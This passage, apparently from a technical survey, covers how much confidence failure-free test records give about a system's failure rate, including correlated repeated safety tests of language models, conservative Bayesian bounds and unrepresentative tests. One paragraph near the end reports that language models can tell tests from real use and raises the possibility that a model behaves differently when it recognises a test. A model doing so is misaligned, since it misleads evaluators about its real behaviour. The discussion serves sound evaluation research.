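Clustered standard errors, like ordinary error bars, are 0 when a record has no failures. They also need many groups. *GYROval* cites about 50 as the usual minimum and notes that with 11 to 20 groups, a test meant to have a 5% false-alarm rate has a rate of 8% to 12%. Bowyer and colleagues argue that clustered standard errors work poorly on small evaluations and find that a Bayesian model of the groups does better.

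Several recent studies have measured ρ by running the same test many times. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) gave AI agents 165 questions from GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use, and 50 from FRAMES, a test of finding and combining facts, and repeated each question 64 times. *Who Gets Named* (2026) collected about 20 answers per prompt to study when language models with web search name individual people. *EVA-Bench* (2026) ran voice agents repeatedly through the same scenarios and measured, among other things, how often they completed the task.

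| Study | What the tests in a group share | ρ | Most a group can be worth (1/ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mustahsan and colleagues, GAIA | One question | 0.30–0.77 | 1.3–3.3 |
| Mustahsan and colleagues, FRAMES | One question | 0.50–0.74 | 1.4–2.0 |
| *Who Gets Named* | One prompt | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| *EVA-Bench*, task completion | One scenario | 0.27–0.31 | 3.2–3.7 |
| Miller, MGSM | One question in ten languages | 0.28 | 3.5 |

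Under the survey correction, even 64 runs of one GAIA question provided only about as much evidence as one to three independent tests. Mustahsan and colleagues treat a high ρ as a good sign because it means an agent behaves consistently on each question. But it also makes a failure-free record weaker evidence, because repeating a question tells us little new about a consistent agent.

These figures come from fairly common outcomes, so they may not apply to rare failures. They still cast doubt on using Chatfield and Farewell's rule for language models. On the hardest GAIA questions, GPT-4o answered correctly only 6.6% of the time, so the rule would cap ρ at about 0.07, but the measured value was 0.30.

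*Who Gets Named* also reports that, by one measure, none of 600 answers for Poland named anyone. It uses the rule of three, which gives an upper bound of 0.5%. The answers came from about 30 prompts, with about 20 answers per prompt. If the study's overall ρ of 0.26 applied to them, they would be equivalent to about 100 independent answers, and the bound would be 2.9%.

### Repeated safety tests

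*Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* gave four models about 225 safety prompts, three times each, at temperature 0, the setting that makes answers least random. On average, 14.4% of answers failed. If the answers had been independent, about 63% of prompt-model pairs would have had no failures in three tries, but 81.7% had none. Under a beta distribution, the 14.4% and 81.7% figures imply that ρ is about 0.8, although part of this correlation reflects differences between the four models. At ρ = 0.8, 100 answers to one prompt are equivalent to 1.25 independent answers by the survey correction, or 2.2 under the beta distribution.

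The study concludes that shallow testing underestimates risk, because more failures appeared with up to 100 answers per prompt. This is true for individual prompts, since three answers will usually miss a failure that happens one time in 20. But extra answers do not change the expected average failure rate over the whole set, so shallow testing does not systematically underestimate that average.

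Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, tested four smaller models on 876 harmful requests, running each request at four temperatures with five random seeds. A judge model labelled every response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. The label varied across the 20 runs for 18% to 28% of the requests, depending on the model. At temperature 0, it varied across the five seeds for 5% to 12%, partly because the judge sometimes gave identical responses different labels.

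Larsen recommends at least three answers per prompt because, for one model, a majority of three matched the majority of all 20 in 95% of cases. This standard is reasonable for deciding what a model usually does, but too weak to support a claim that the model does not fail, since a prompt that produces full compliance in 2 of 20 runs still counts as a refusal. Among the 454 prompt-model pairs with any compliance, the median expected number of tries before the model complied was only two. Even 20 runs catch mainly frequent failures, because a prompt with a 1% failure rate would pass all of them 82% of the time.

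Counting partial compliance as failure can help with estimating ρ if partial and full compliance cluster in the same way. In Larsen's main analysis of Llama 3.1 8B, 5.9% of responses complied fully and another 10.9% complied in part, so counting both would nearly triple the number of failures.

### Spending a fixed budget

For a claim about all use, a fixed number of tests goes furthest with one answer per prompt. The first answer to a prompt counts as a full test and every later one counts for less. At ρ = 0.5, which is within the range that Mustahsan and colleagues measured, 3,000 passes give these 95% bounds:

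| Prompts × answers | Beta distribution | Least favourable distribution | Each prompt counts once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 × 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 300 × 10 | 0.003 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 30 × 100 | 0.019 | 0.050 | 0.095 |

With one answer per prompt, the bound also no longer depends on ρ, so the assessor doesn't have to defend a value for it.

Spreading tests over more prompts also helps when some tests fail. Mustahsan and colleagues write the variance of an estimated success rate as σ_b²/n + σ_w²/(nT), where n is the number of prompts, T is the number of runs of each, and σ_b² and σ_w² are the variances between and within prompts. If the total number of runs, nT, is fixed, increasing n shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. With 400 runs and a between-prompt variance five times the within-prompt variance, the standard error is 68% lower for 100 prompts run four times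 each than for ten prompts run 40 times each.

Repeating prompts makes sense when new ones are expensive. If writing and checking a prompt costs nine times as much as collecting and judging an answer, the formula from the health survey gives three answers per prompt at ρ = 0.5. Repeating prompts is also the right choice when the claim concerns a fixed list of prompts, or when an attacker could keep retrying the same request.

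Lowering the temperature to make the answers less random does not help. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that ρ = 1/3. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong, and ρ rises to 1. Testing at temperature 0 also provides little evidence about a product that runs at a higher temperature.

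Different prompts may also form groups. Larsen removed near-copies from the combined prompt sets, which left 491 of AdvBench's 520 prompts, but prompts with different wording can still share a topic. Of the 112 requests for copyrighted text, 89% produced unstable decisions, while none of the 15 requests about self-harm did. The models complied with the copyright requests 45.9% of the time, the highest rate for any topic. A test set without copyright requests would have missed these failures however many prompts it contained. Testers who know the topics can avoid this by covering each one in proportion to real use. Otherwise, the cautious approach is to treat each topic as a group and count the topics tested rather than the prompts.

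## Bounds when the degree of correlation is unknown

Every correction in the last two sections needs a value for λ or ρ, which can't be estimated from a failure-free record alone. But an assessor may know, for example, that testers reset the system before each demand, so the results are probably independent. *Conservative Bayesian inference* turns partial knowledge of this kind into a minimum level of confidence. When Salako and Zhao applied it to correlated tests, they found that an assessor who allows any chance of positive correlation can be less confident in a system after a very long failure-free record than before the first test.

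### The method with independent tests

Few assessors could defend a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of failure rates. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Peter Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only the few probabilities that the evidence supports. The result is the lowest posterior confidence given by any prior consistent with those probabilities.

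The simplest version needs three numbers:

- ε is the engineering goal, the failure rate that the developers aimed for.
- θ is the assessor's confidence, before testing, that the failure rate is no higher than ε.
- b is the bound that the system must meet, which is higher than ε.

The worst prior is easy to find. The probability θ has to lie somewhere between 0 and ε. Within that range, a system with a rate of exactly ε is the least likely to pass every test, so a failure-free record supports it least. The remaining probability, 1 − θ, can lie anywhere above ε. It does the most damage just above b, where the claim is false but a clean record is still as likely as possible. Bayes' rule then gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is within the bound:

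confidence = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Because b is larger than ε, the second term in the denominator shrinks faster than the first, and confidence rises towards certainty. Reaching a confidence of c takes about this many passes:

n ≈ ln[c/(1 − c) × (1 − θ)/θ] / (b − ε)

Suppose an assessor is 75% sure that a system's failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and the required bound is 1 in 10,000. The formula gives 20,500 passes for 95% confidence and 38,800 for 99%, compared with about 30,000 and 46,000 for an ordinary confidence bound. An assessor who thinks there is a 50% chance that the system has no faults (θ = 0.5 and ε = 0) needs 2.94/b passes for 95% confidence, which is almost the same as the 3/b given by the rule of three.

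Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) argued in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that earlier calculations of the miles needed to prove self-driving cars safe had ignored what engineers know before road testing. For example, if an assessor is already 90% sure that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, it takes about 69 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to reach 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. But the assessor had most of that confidence before testing began, so someone has to justify the 90%.

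More tests are needed when less is specified about the prior. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* returns to Littlewood and Wright's stopping rule, under which software must have about a 99% chance of handling its next 46 demands. With a complete uniform prior, 4,602 passes are enough. The paper then keeps only the probability which that prior assigns to each of three ranges of failure probability: below one in a million, between one in a million and 1 in 10,000, and above 1 in 10,000. The worst prior that agrees with these three values requires 46,861 passes, about ten times as many.

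An assessor uses the worst prior to find the minimum and doesn't have to believe that prior. The prior that gives the lowest confidence in a bound may not give the lowest chance of surviving the next 46 demands, so an assessor can't use one pessimistic prior for every question.

### Adding doubt about independence

Salako and Zhao apply the method to the Klotz model, in which x is the failure rate and λ is the probability that a failure follows a failure. The assessor also supplies φ₁, the prior probability that the tests are negatively correlated (λ below x), and φ₂, the prior probability that they are positively correlated (λ above x). The remaining probability, 1 − φ₁ − φ₂, is the assessor's confidence that the tests are independent. Neither φ₁ nor φ₂ measures how strong the correlation might be.

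Their two papers differ in what they require about the failure rate. In the earlier one, Salako and Zhao assume that the assessor has a complete prior for x but knows nothing about λ beyond φ₁ and φ₂. In the later one, the assessor states only θ and ε, as in the simple version above. For that case, if φ₁ is at most θ and φ₂ is at most 1 − θ, the worst prior contains just four kinds of system:

| Failure rate | Correlation | Prior probability | Chance of passing n tests |
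|---|---|---|---|
| ε | None | θ − φ₁ | (1 − ε)ⁿ |
| ε | As negative as possible (λ = 0) | φ₁ | Very slightly below (1 − ε)ⁿ |
| Just above b | None | 1 − θ − φ₂ | (1 − b)ⁿ |
| Just above b | Perfect (λ = 1) | φ₂ | 1 − b |

The last row does the damage. A system with λ = 1 repeats its first result for ever, so once it has passed the first test, more passes are no evidence against it. Ignoring the tiny effect of negative correlation, the lowest confidence is

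θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ − φ₂)(1 − b)ⁿ + φ₂(1 − b)]

As n grows, every term shrinks towards zero except φ₂(1 − b), so confidence falls to zero too.

### Rising and falling confidence

The earlier paper illustrates this with a reactor protection system and a target of 1 in 10,000, the figure set for the backup system at Sizewell B. Three assessors have different beta priors for the failure rate, all with a mean of 1 in 10,000. Each assigns a 5% probability to negative correlation and 5% to positive correlation. Confidence in the target rises to a peak, then falls towards zero. Salako and Zhao prove that this happens for any continuous prior whenever φ₂ is above zero.

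Working through their formula for the three priors gives these approximate figures:

| Prior for the failure rate | Confidence before testing | Peak confidence | After 100,000 passes | After 1 million passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(2, 20,000) | 59% | 76%, near 20,000 passes | 36% | 0.8% |
| Beta(1, 10,000) | 63% | 83%, near 22,000 passes | 65% | 17% |
| Beta(0.1, 1,000) | 83% | 93%, near 30,000 passes | 93% | 91% |

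If the assessors had been certain of independence, all three would have been more than 99.9% confident after 100,000 passes.

The last prior behaves differently because it gives much more weight to failure rates very close to zero. Systems that good can easily pass a million tests, so they remain a credible explanation of the record. Confidence still falls to zero eventually, but it takes about 10¹⁶ passes to reach 50%. The collapse therefore requires both a bad system that can pass any number of tests and a prior whose good systems are unlikely to pass that many.

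An assessor who thinks the software may have no faults at all removes the second condition. A fault-free system passes every test, so ε is 0 and the first term in the formula stays at θ. As passes accumulate, the ordinary bad systems drop out and confidence levels off at

θ / [θ + (1 − b)φ₂]

In the later paper's reactor example, the assessor is 70% sure that the software is fault-free. With φ₂ = 0.05 and b = 1 in 10,000, confidence levels off at 0.7/(0.7 + 0.049995), or about 93%. Further testing can't raise it, because a fault-free system and a perfectly correlated bad one would both keep passing. To reach 99%, the assessor would need other evidence that reduces φ₂ to about 0.007.

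Even a small φ₂ can make a bound too high to be useful for a safety system. Salako and Zhao consider 100,000 passes with ε = 10⁻⁵. An assessor who is certain that the tests are independent can be 99% confident that the failure rate is below 4.7 × 10⁻⁵. With φ₂ = 0.0035, or about one chance in 286 that the tests are positively correlated, they report a bound of about 0.1, more than 2,000 times as high. Their formula gives 0.26 instead with θ = 0.7, the value that reproduces their bound for independent tests.

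By the same formula, the bound is still only 8 × 10⁻⁵ when φ₂ is 0.25%, but it jumps to about 0.04 when φ₂ is 0.27%. For 99% confidence, the good systems' term must be at least 99 times the sum of all the others. After 100,000 passes, the good systems' term has shrunk from 0.7 to about 0.26, so the others can total at most 0.0026. If φ₂ alone exceeds that, no low bound can reach 99% confidence. Surely no assessor can tell a 0.25% doubt from a 0.27% doubt, so the bound is unreliable in this range.

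Negative correlation between test results makes almost no difference when failures are rare, as with the ordinary confidence bound. Salako and Zhao suggest that it might arise if testers mixed very hard demands with easy ones, so that successes quickly followed each failure. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, even the strongest possible negative correlation reduces the chance of passing 100,000 tests by only about 0.1% of its value.

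### What a single failure reveals

One failure among many successes rules out perfect correlation, the case that made confidence collapse. Salako and Zhao conclude that a test record with a few failures can eventually support more confidence than a failure-free one.

Self-driving cars illustrate this, with prior values taken from *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). The required bound is one fatal mile in 100 million, roughly the human rate. The engineering goal is a hundred times lower, and the assessor is certain that the true rate is at least 10⁻¹⁵ per mile. This lower limit matters once a failure has occurred. Without it, the worst prior could place all the probability of meeting the engineering goal on a rate of exactly zero, and a single death would then prove that the car did not meet the goal.

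A record of 20 billion miles could come from a good car that meets the goal of 10⁻¹⁰ and whose failures are independent, or from a bad car with a failure rate just above 10⁻⁸ whose failures may cluster.

The good car had only a 14% chance of producing a record with no deaths. A perfectly correlated bad car was almost certain to produce one, so such a record favours the bad car by about 7 to 1.

Now suppose there was one fatal mile, with successes on both sides. The bad car has a high average failure rate, so it could fail this seldom only if its failures came in long bursts. The version that best fits the record has bursts averaging 100 miles, but then only 1 burst in 100 would end after a single mile. The evidence now favours the good car by about 100 to 1, because the record includes the length of a burst, which a clean record can't. Two fatal miles in a row would be much less reassuring,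 and Salako and Zhao find that consecutive failures require more further testing than isolated ones. Each additional failure also requires much more testing.

Their claim that confidence eventually approaches certainty after a few failures would be true if something fixed λ well below 1. But the worst prior can use any λ below 1, and the λ that best fits the record moves closer to 1 as the record grows. After 200 billion miles and one isolated failure, the best-fitting bad car has λ = 0.999 and makes the record about 6,600 times as likely as the good car does, since the good car should have failed about 20 times. A single failure therefore delays the collapse in confidence but does not prevent it. The full calculation lowers confidence further, because a good car may also have a rate near 10⁻¹⁵, which would make even one failure very unlikely.

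No self-driving fleet has driven close to 20 billion miles. At realistic distances, the collapse matters less than the upper limit on confidence, which is about θ/(θ + φ₂) when there have been no failures. In the earlier example, an assessor who was 90% sure that the car was very safe needed 69 million miles to reach 95% confidence. If that assessor also gave positive correlation a 5% probability, confidence could never exceed 0.9/0.95, or 94.7%.

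### Limiting the correlation

Perfect correlation is an extreme assumption. Suppose the assessor can rule out values of λ above some limit λmax, perhaps because failures of earlier versions came in short bursts. The worst bad system then has a failure rate just above b and λ = λmax. Its onset probability is about (1 − λmax)b, so it passes n tests with probability of about e^(−n(1 − λmax)b). A good system with rate ε passes with probability of about e^(−nε). The odds of the good system against this bad one are therefore about

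(θ/φ₂) × e^(n[(1 − λmax)b − ε])

The odds grow with n only if

ε < (1 − λmax)b

Bursts last 1/(1 − λmax) demands on average at the limit, so the engineering goal must be stricter than the required bound by a factor larger than the longest plausible average burst. If the goal is ten times stricter but bursts could average 20 demands, more passes will eventually reduce confidence, as they do under perfect correlation.

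The table shows the effect for θ = 0.75, φ₂ = 0.05, ε = 10⁻⁵ and b = 10⁻⁴. For these values, the critical value of λmax is about 0.9.

| Highest λ allowed | Passes for 95% confidence | Passes for 99% confidence | Confidence in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independence certain (φ₂ = 0) | 20,500 | 38,800 | Approaches 100% |
| 0.5 | 25,000 | 53,300 | Approaches 100% |
| 0.8 | 39,500 | 189,000 | Approaches 100% |
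| 0.9 | Never in practice | Never in practice | Stays near 94% |
| 0.95 | Never | Never | Falls to 0 |
| 1 | Never | Never | Falls to 0 |

With a limit of 0.5, doubts about independence make little difference, and the 95% target can still be met with a limit of 0.8. The limit doesn't have to be precise as long as it is well below the critical value. If the software may be fault-free, ε is 0 and confidence approaches certainty with any limit below 1, though slowly if the limit is close to 1.

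Restarting the system has a similar effect. Each time a perfectly correlated system restarts, it has a new chance to fail, with probability b. If testers restart it after every r tests, it passes n tests with probability about e^(−nb/r), and confidence grows as long as r is smaller than b/ε. In the example, runs must be shorter than ten tests. Runs of five have the same effect as limiting λ to 0.8, so 99% confidence again takes 189,000 passes. If frequent restarts would make the tests unrealistic, testers need evidence about λ instead.

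### Whether the worst case is too pessimistic

There are good reasons to think the method is too conservative. An assessor might think that slight positive correlation, with λ at perhaps 0.01, is quite likely and that strong correlation is almost impossible. Slight correlation barely affects a bound, but φ₂ includes its full probability, and the worst-case prior assigns all of φ₂ to perfect correlation. In the fault-free reactor example, an assessor who sets φ₂ at 30% or more starts with 70% confidence and stays at almost exactly 70% however many tests pass, even if they expect only slight correlation.

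Confidence stays high for longer under a less extreme prior. If the assessor in the table above spreads the 5% probability of positive correlation evenly over all values of λ instead of putting it all at 1, confidence rises to about 98% after 100,000 passes and is still 96% after 300,000. With all 5% at λ = 1, those figures are 85% and 43%. Even with the spread-out prior, confidence drops to about 6% after a million passes, in large part because a good system with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would be expected to fail ten times in that many tests. An assessor who saw no failures would want to consider even lower rates, to which the worst prior assigns no probability.

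The worst-case prior can also imply little risk during an uninterrupted run. After a million passes with all 5% at λ = 1, the assessor is more than 99.9% sure that the system misses its target. Yet under the same prior, the chance that the next demand fails is about 7 in a billion, because a perfectly correlated system that has passed once will never fail in the same run. Such a system can fail only when it is started afresh, and each fresh start fails with a probability of about 1 in 10,000. For a system that runs without interruption, a claim about its next demands would be more useful than a claim about its failure rate. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that such claims may be more or less sensitive to doubts about independence and recommend studying them. These claims would need a separate calculation, because each claim has its own worst-case prior.

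Salako and Zhao respond to the charge of pessimism by arguing that the worst prior is consistent with everything the assessor has said, so without further evidence the assessor has no grounds for excluding it and should take its consequences seriously. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* defends a more extreme result in the same way. If the assessor states only a probability that the failure rate is below a single threshold, then one failure reduces the guaranteed chance of future success to zero, however many successes come before or after it. The paper calls the objection that this is too conservative "misguided", because the result reflects how little the assessor could rule out.

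This reply correctly explains what the number means. A confidence of zero is the minimum that the stated beliefs guarantee, not a finding that the system is unsafe. The reply is less convincing as a defence of asking only for φ₂. Assessors usually know more than whether correlation is present, and the calculation above shows that even a rough upper limit on λ can make a useless result useful. A practical assessment should therefore also include that limit and the evidence for it.

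### Limits of the Klotz model

The guarantee also depends on the Klotz model, in which each result depends only on the one before. The model uses one number, λ, for the clustering of both failures and successes, and λ stays fixed for as long as the system operates. But a change in the software's internal state could make failures much more likely for a time, and a repair could change both the failure rate and how failures cluster. The model also treats all failures alike, although some may be harmless.

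Salako and Zhao suggest handling such doubts in the same way as doubts about independence, by replacing the model with a slightly more general one that includes it as a special case and seeing how much confidence drops. They take the idea from the statistician David Draper, who proposed in 1995 that analysts unsure of a model should expand it. Salako and Zhao add the search for the worst prior. Without new evidence, a more general model can only lower the guaranteed confidence or leave it unchanged. The approach can therefore show that a claim is fragile, but making the claim stronger requires knowledge about how the system fails.

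Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, studied software that monitors a self-driving car and decides whether to intervene. The software can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by missing a real danger, so their model has three states, one for success and one for each kind of failure. The chance of each state depends on the previous result. The assessor states a probability η that the results are independent.

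In their example, the required bound is 1 in 100 and the engineering goal is 1 in 10,000. Distinguishing kinds of failure does not change the outcome found in the simpler model. For every value of η below 1, confidence still eventually falls to zero as failure-free results accumulate. It stays close to the independent-test figure longer when η and the prior confidence in the goal are both near 1. Salako and Muhammad give the example of lasting road conditions that make long stretches easy even for unreliable software.

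They also show that omitting a detail can make a supposedly conservative analysis optimistic, even when the tests are independent. Suppose the software makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one error. An assessor who knows only that an error occurred needs roughly 10 billion more correct decisions to regain 95% confidence, while one who also knows which kind of error it was needs about 10 trillion. The second number is larger because good software might almost never make that kind of error, so seeing one would be strong evidence that this software isn't good. If the assessor can't rule out that good software never makes that kind of error, no number of further correct decisions will restore confidence.

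Peter Popov had found a similar problem when he compared two assessments of a self-driving car. One used conservative Bayesian inference and ignored the car's different operating conditions, while the other used ordinary Bayesian analysis and included them. The conservative method did not always give the more cautious answer. Salako and Muhammad reply that it would have done so if it had included the operating conditions, since its guarantee covers only priors used with the same evidence and model. They are correct, but their explanation supports Popov's practical point that an assessor can search every possible prior and still be too optimistic if the model leaves out something that affects how the system fails.

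## Unrepresentative tests and undetected failures

The bounds so far assume that testers draw their tests from real use and that the oracle recognises every failure. If either assumption is wrong, a system can pass every test for a reason unrelated to its reliability, and more tests of the same kind then add no evidence that it is reliable. The effect resembles perfect serial correlation, except that restarting the system doesn't help.

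Bertolino and Strigini (1996), in *On the use of testability measures for dependability assessment*, ask whether a long run of passes shows that a program has few faults or that the testing is ineffective. Suppose an assessor thinks there is a 20% chance that a program fails on 1% of demands, and an 80% chance that it has no faults. The assessor also thinks there is a 5% chance, regardless of whether the program is faulty, that the test equipment can't detect its failures. After 3,000 passes, the probability that the program is faulty falls to 1.2%. It would still be 1.2% after 3 million passes, because a faulty program that passes even 3,000 tests is almost certainly running on equipment that can't detect its failures. Running a program with a known fault on the same equipment would be more useful than running more of the same tests, because it would check whether the equipment detects failures.

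### A bound for mismatched tests

Testers often know roughly how their tests differ from real use. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate how much of the bound survives in that case. They divide demands into classes, such as the types of accident that a reactor protection system must handle. For each class i:

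- pᵢ is its share of demands in real use.
- nᵢ is the number of tests from that class, all of them passed.
- qᵢ is its unknown failure rate.

The system's failure rate and its chance of passing every test are then

failure rate = Σ pᵢqᵢ

P(all pass) = ∏ (1 − qᵢ)^(nᵢ)

To get the ordinary bound, the assessor rules out every failure rate that would make a clean record less likely than α. Here the assessor does the same with combinations of class failure rates, and the bound is the largest value of Σ pᵢqᵢ among the combinations that remain.

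A simple approximation comes from replacing (1 − qᵢ)^(nᵢ) with e^(−nᵢqᵢ), which is never smaller. The condition becomes

Σ nᵢqᵢ ≤ −ln(α)

The left side is the number of failures that the tests would produce on average, and at 95% confidence the right side is about 3. The worst system is therefore the one that fails most in real use while averaging no more than three failures in the tests. Raising qᵢ slightly increases the real failure rate in proportion to pᵢ and the expected test failures in proportion to nᵢ. The worst system has all its failures in the class where pᵢ/nᵢ is largest, which gives

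bound ≈ −ln(α) × max(pᵢ/nᵢ)

If the tests match real use, pᵢ/nᵢ is 1/n for every class and the bound is the usual 3/n. Otherwise, the class tested least relative to its use determines the bound. If a class is 30 times as common in use as in testing, the bound is up to about 30 times as high.

Suppose testers run 2,990 tests of one class and 10 of another, and the second class turns out to make up 10% of real use. An assessor who ignored the mismatch would report a bound of 0.001. The approximation gives 3 × 0.1/10, or 0.03. The exact bound is 0.1 × (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), or 0.026. The approximation is conservative because it is always higher than the exact bound.

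Another 3,000 tests in the same proportions would lower the exact bound only to 0.014, but 290 more tests of the second class alone would bring it back below 0.001.

The bound has a simple form because, in the worst case, all the failures are in one class. Bishop and Povyakalo criticise an earlier formula by W. Ehrenberger, −ln(α) × Σ pᵢ²/nᵢ, which in effect spreads the expected test failures over the classes in proportion to their use. In the example, Ehrenberger's formula gives about 0.004, less than a sixth of the exact bound.

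### What the bound assumes

Within each class, the tests must still be independent and resemble real use. If all the tests of pipe breaks simulate large breaks, the bound doesn't apply to small ones, which the testers should have treated as a separate class. The oracle must also detect every failure.

For a class with no tests, the record is compatible with any failure rate up to 100%. If that class makes up 1% of real use, the upper bound on the overall failure rate can't fall below 1%, however many tests the system passes in the other classes. If nobody knows how common the untested class is, there is no useful bound.

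The method is pessimistic in one respect, because passes in one class don't count as evidence about another. Littlewood and Strigini point out that this is usually unrealistic. Different kinds of demand often use some of the same code, and the same people wrote all of it. However, using passes in one class as evidence about another requires an argument about how the classes are related.

Testers who are unsure how common a class is in real use can compensate in advance by adding tests of that class. If its share of real use might exceed its share of n tests by Δp, they add n × Δp tests. In Bishop and Povyakalo's example, 3,000 tests include only six from the rarest of five classes. If that class could be ten percentage points more common in use, the exact bound rises from 0.001 to 0.040. Adding 300 tests of the rarest class reduces the worst case to 0.0022. Adding 300 tests to every class,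 1,500 in all, restores the original bound whichever class is more common.

Very rare classes need fewer tests. Bishop and Povyakalo suggest a minimum of five tests per class in a programme of 4,600 tests. Even with 50 rare classes, this would add at most 250 tests, and the bound would hold as long as no rare class made up more than about 0.1% of real use. If testers knew nothing about the mix of demands, they would have to test each class as though it were the only one. With five classes, a 95% bound of 0.001 would then take about 15,000 tests instead of 3,000.

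### Experiments on programs with known faults

Dividing demands into classes works only if the testers choose the right classes. In *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile* (2002), Bishop instead compares how often each piece of code runs in testing and in use.

He starts from a different kind of bound, for a program whose developers repair each fault when it first causes a failure. If a fault causes a failure with probability λ per test, the probability that it causes none in T tests and then causes one on the next is λ(1 − λ)ᵀ. This is less than 1/(eT) for any λ, where e is about 2.718. With N faults, the probability of failure on the next test is therefore below N/(eT). For 12 faults and 10,000 tests, the bound is 0.00044. Unlike an ordinary confidence bound, this one requires an estimate of the number of faults.

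To adjust this figure for a change in use, Bishop assumes that every line of code is equally likely to contain a fault, and that a fault causes failures in proportion to how often its code runs. For each line, he divides the number of runs per demand in use by the number in testing. He then multiplies the bound by the average of these ratios over all lines. In a program with a main part and two branches, all of equal length, the bound rises by a factor of about 17 if tests follow one branch 99% of the time but real use splits evenly. Almost all of the increase comes from the rarely tested branch, which runs 50 times as often in use as in testing.

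Bishop applied the method to a program that calculates a reactor's power from sensor readings and decides whether to shut it down. He ran it for 10,000 cycles with each of three patterns of input: values spread evenly over their range, values mostly near the middle, and values mostly near the extremes. Counting how often each piece of code ran gave these factors:

| Inputs in testing | Used with even inputs | Used with middle inputs | Used with extreme inputs | Predicted maximum for any use |
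|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 6.6 |
| Middle | 115 | 1.0 | 346 | 1,059 |
| Extreme | 3.2 | 6.2 | 1.0 | 10 |

Testing with middle values was by far the worst preparation for other uses. Much of the code deals with readings near the limits of their range, and middle values seldom make it run. Six pieces of code never ran, although they could have. After 10,000 such tests, switching to extreme values would raise the bound on the failure rate from 0.00044 to about 0.15.

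The program had 12 known faults. Bishop activated them one at a time, measured how often each caused a failure under each pattern of input, and calculated what would happen if the pattern changed after a given number of tests. Changing from middle values to evenly spread values raised the failure rate sharply, though it stayed within the rescaled bound, and the reverse change lowered the failure rate. He found similar agreement for a European Space Agency program with 28 known faults and two patterns of use, where the predicted factors were only 1.1 and 3.8.

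These results are good evidence that a seemingly modest change in inputs can have a very large effect. They are weaker evidence for the formula, because they cover only two programs and the method misses changes in inputs that make faulty code fail more often without making it run more often. The factor is also an average over possible locations of the faults, so a program whose faults are all in code that the tests seldom reach could do much worse. Bishop suggests adding tests of that code rather than replacing realistic tests with evenly balanced ones. He also suggests monitoring which code runs once the system is in use.

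### Differences that nobody suspects

Some differences between testing and use are of a kind the testers have not thought of. Ladkin and Littlewood give the example of software with a maintenance mode that lets engineers inspect its internal data. A particular combination of inputs switches this mode on, and the software then stops performing its critical function. The supplier knows the combination, but a customer who wants to rely on the software's operating record may not.

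The record contains no examples of this mode, because nobody considered it relevant to normal operation. If the combination sometimes occurs by accident in the customer's application, the software will fail there despite its perfect record, even though the two sets of inputs match in every other respect. In the earlier GPS example, the developer had designed the software not to depend on the signal, and the software used no outside code known to need it. Nobody would have thought of "GPS unavailable" as a class of demands until the assessors jammed the signal.

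A small mismatch between the tests and future use can raise the failure rate by only a small amount. If a fraction δ of real demands is of a kind that the tests leave out, and the tests match the rest, the failure rate can exceed the tested rate by at most δ. When the maintenance combination occurs once in 10,000 demands, a bound of 0.001 becomes at most 0.0011. Ladkin and Littlewood conclude, more strictly, that the distribution of inputs in the record must be identical to the one in future use, not just similar. Taken literally, this would rule out almost every claim based on testing.

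The same mismatch would make a bound of one in a million worthless. Littlewood and Strigini make this point about small errors in the operational profile generally. Such errors are another reason very low failure rates are hard to demonstrate. The assessor also has to justify a value for δ, which is hardest for differences that nobody suspects.

Representative tests are hardest to design for new software because there is no record of how people use it. Littlewood and Strigini observe that people often use new functions in ways designers did not foresee, and that adding a function can change how often people use the old ones. An average usage profile may also not match any single user. They recommend recording real use and comparing it with the tests, which can at least reveal gross errors.

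Language models can sometimes distinguish tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its passes support a bound on its failure rate only for demands that it takes to be tests.

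### Failures that the oracle misses

Ladkin and Littlewood's other strict condition is that every failure must be detected, including any masked by another failure. This can be reasonable for reactor protection, since almost every simulated accident should end in a shutdown, but it is much less reasonable when the output is a long calculation or a piece of text.

Suppose the oracle detects each failure with probability d, independently of everything else. Littlewood and Strigini call d the oracle's *coverage*. A system with failure rate p then produces a detected failure with probability pd, so it passes n tests with probability (1 − pd)ⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives

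p = (1 − α^(1/n))/d ≈ 3/(nd)

at 95% confidence. After 3,000 passes, the bound is 0.0011 if d is 0.9 and 0.002 if d is 0.5. Even an oracle that misses nine failures out of ten only raises the bound to 0.01, and ten times as many tests would make up for it.

The assessor can estimate d by running the oracle on known failures. Suppose it detects all 30 of 30. To be 95% confident in the final bound, the assessor can allow a 2.5% chance of error in the lower limit for d and another 2.5% in the upper limit for the rate of detected failures. These limits are 0.88 and 0.00123. Dividing the second by the first gives an upper bound of 0.0014 on the rate of all failures, detected or not.

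This calculation works only if the known failures are representative of the ones that might remain. If the oracle always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests can bound the rate of that kind. This problem can easily go unnoticed, because the known failures include only those that somebody detected. If the assessor collected them with the same oracle, it will catch every one and d will seem to be 1.

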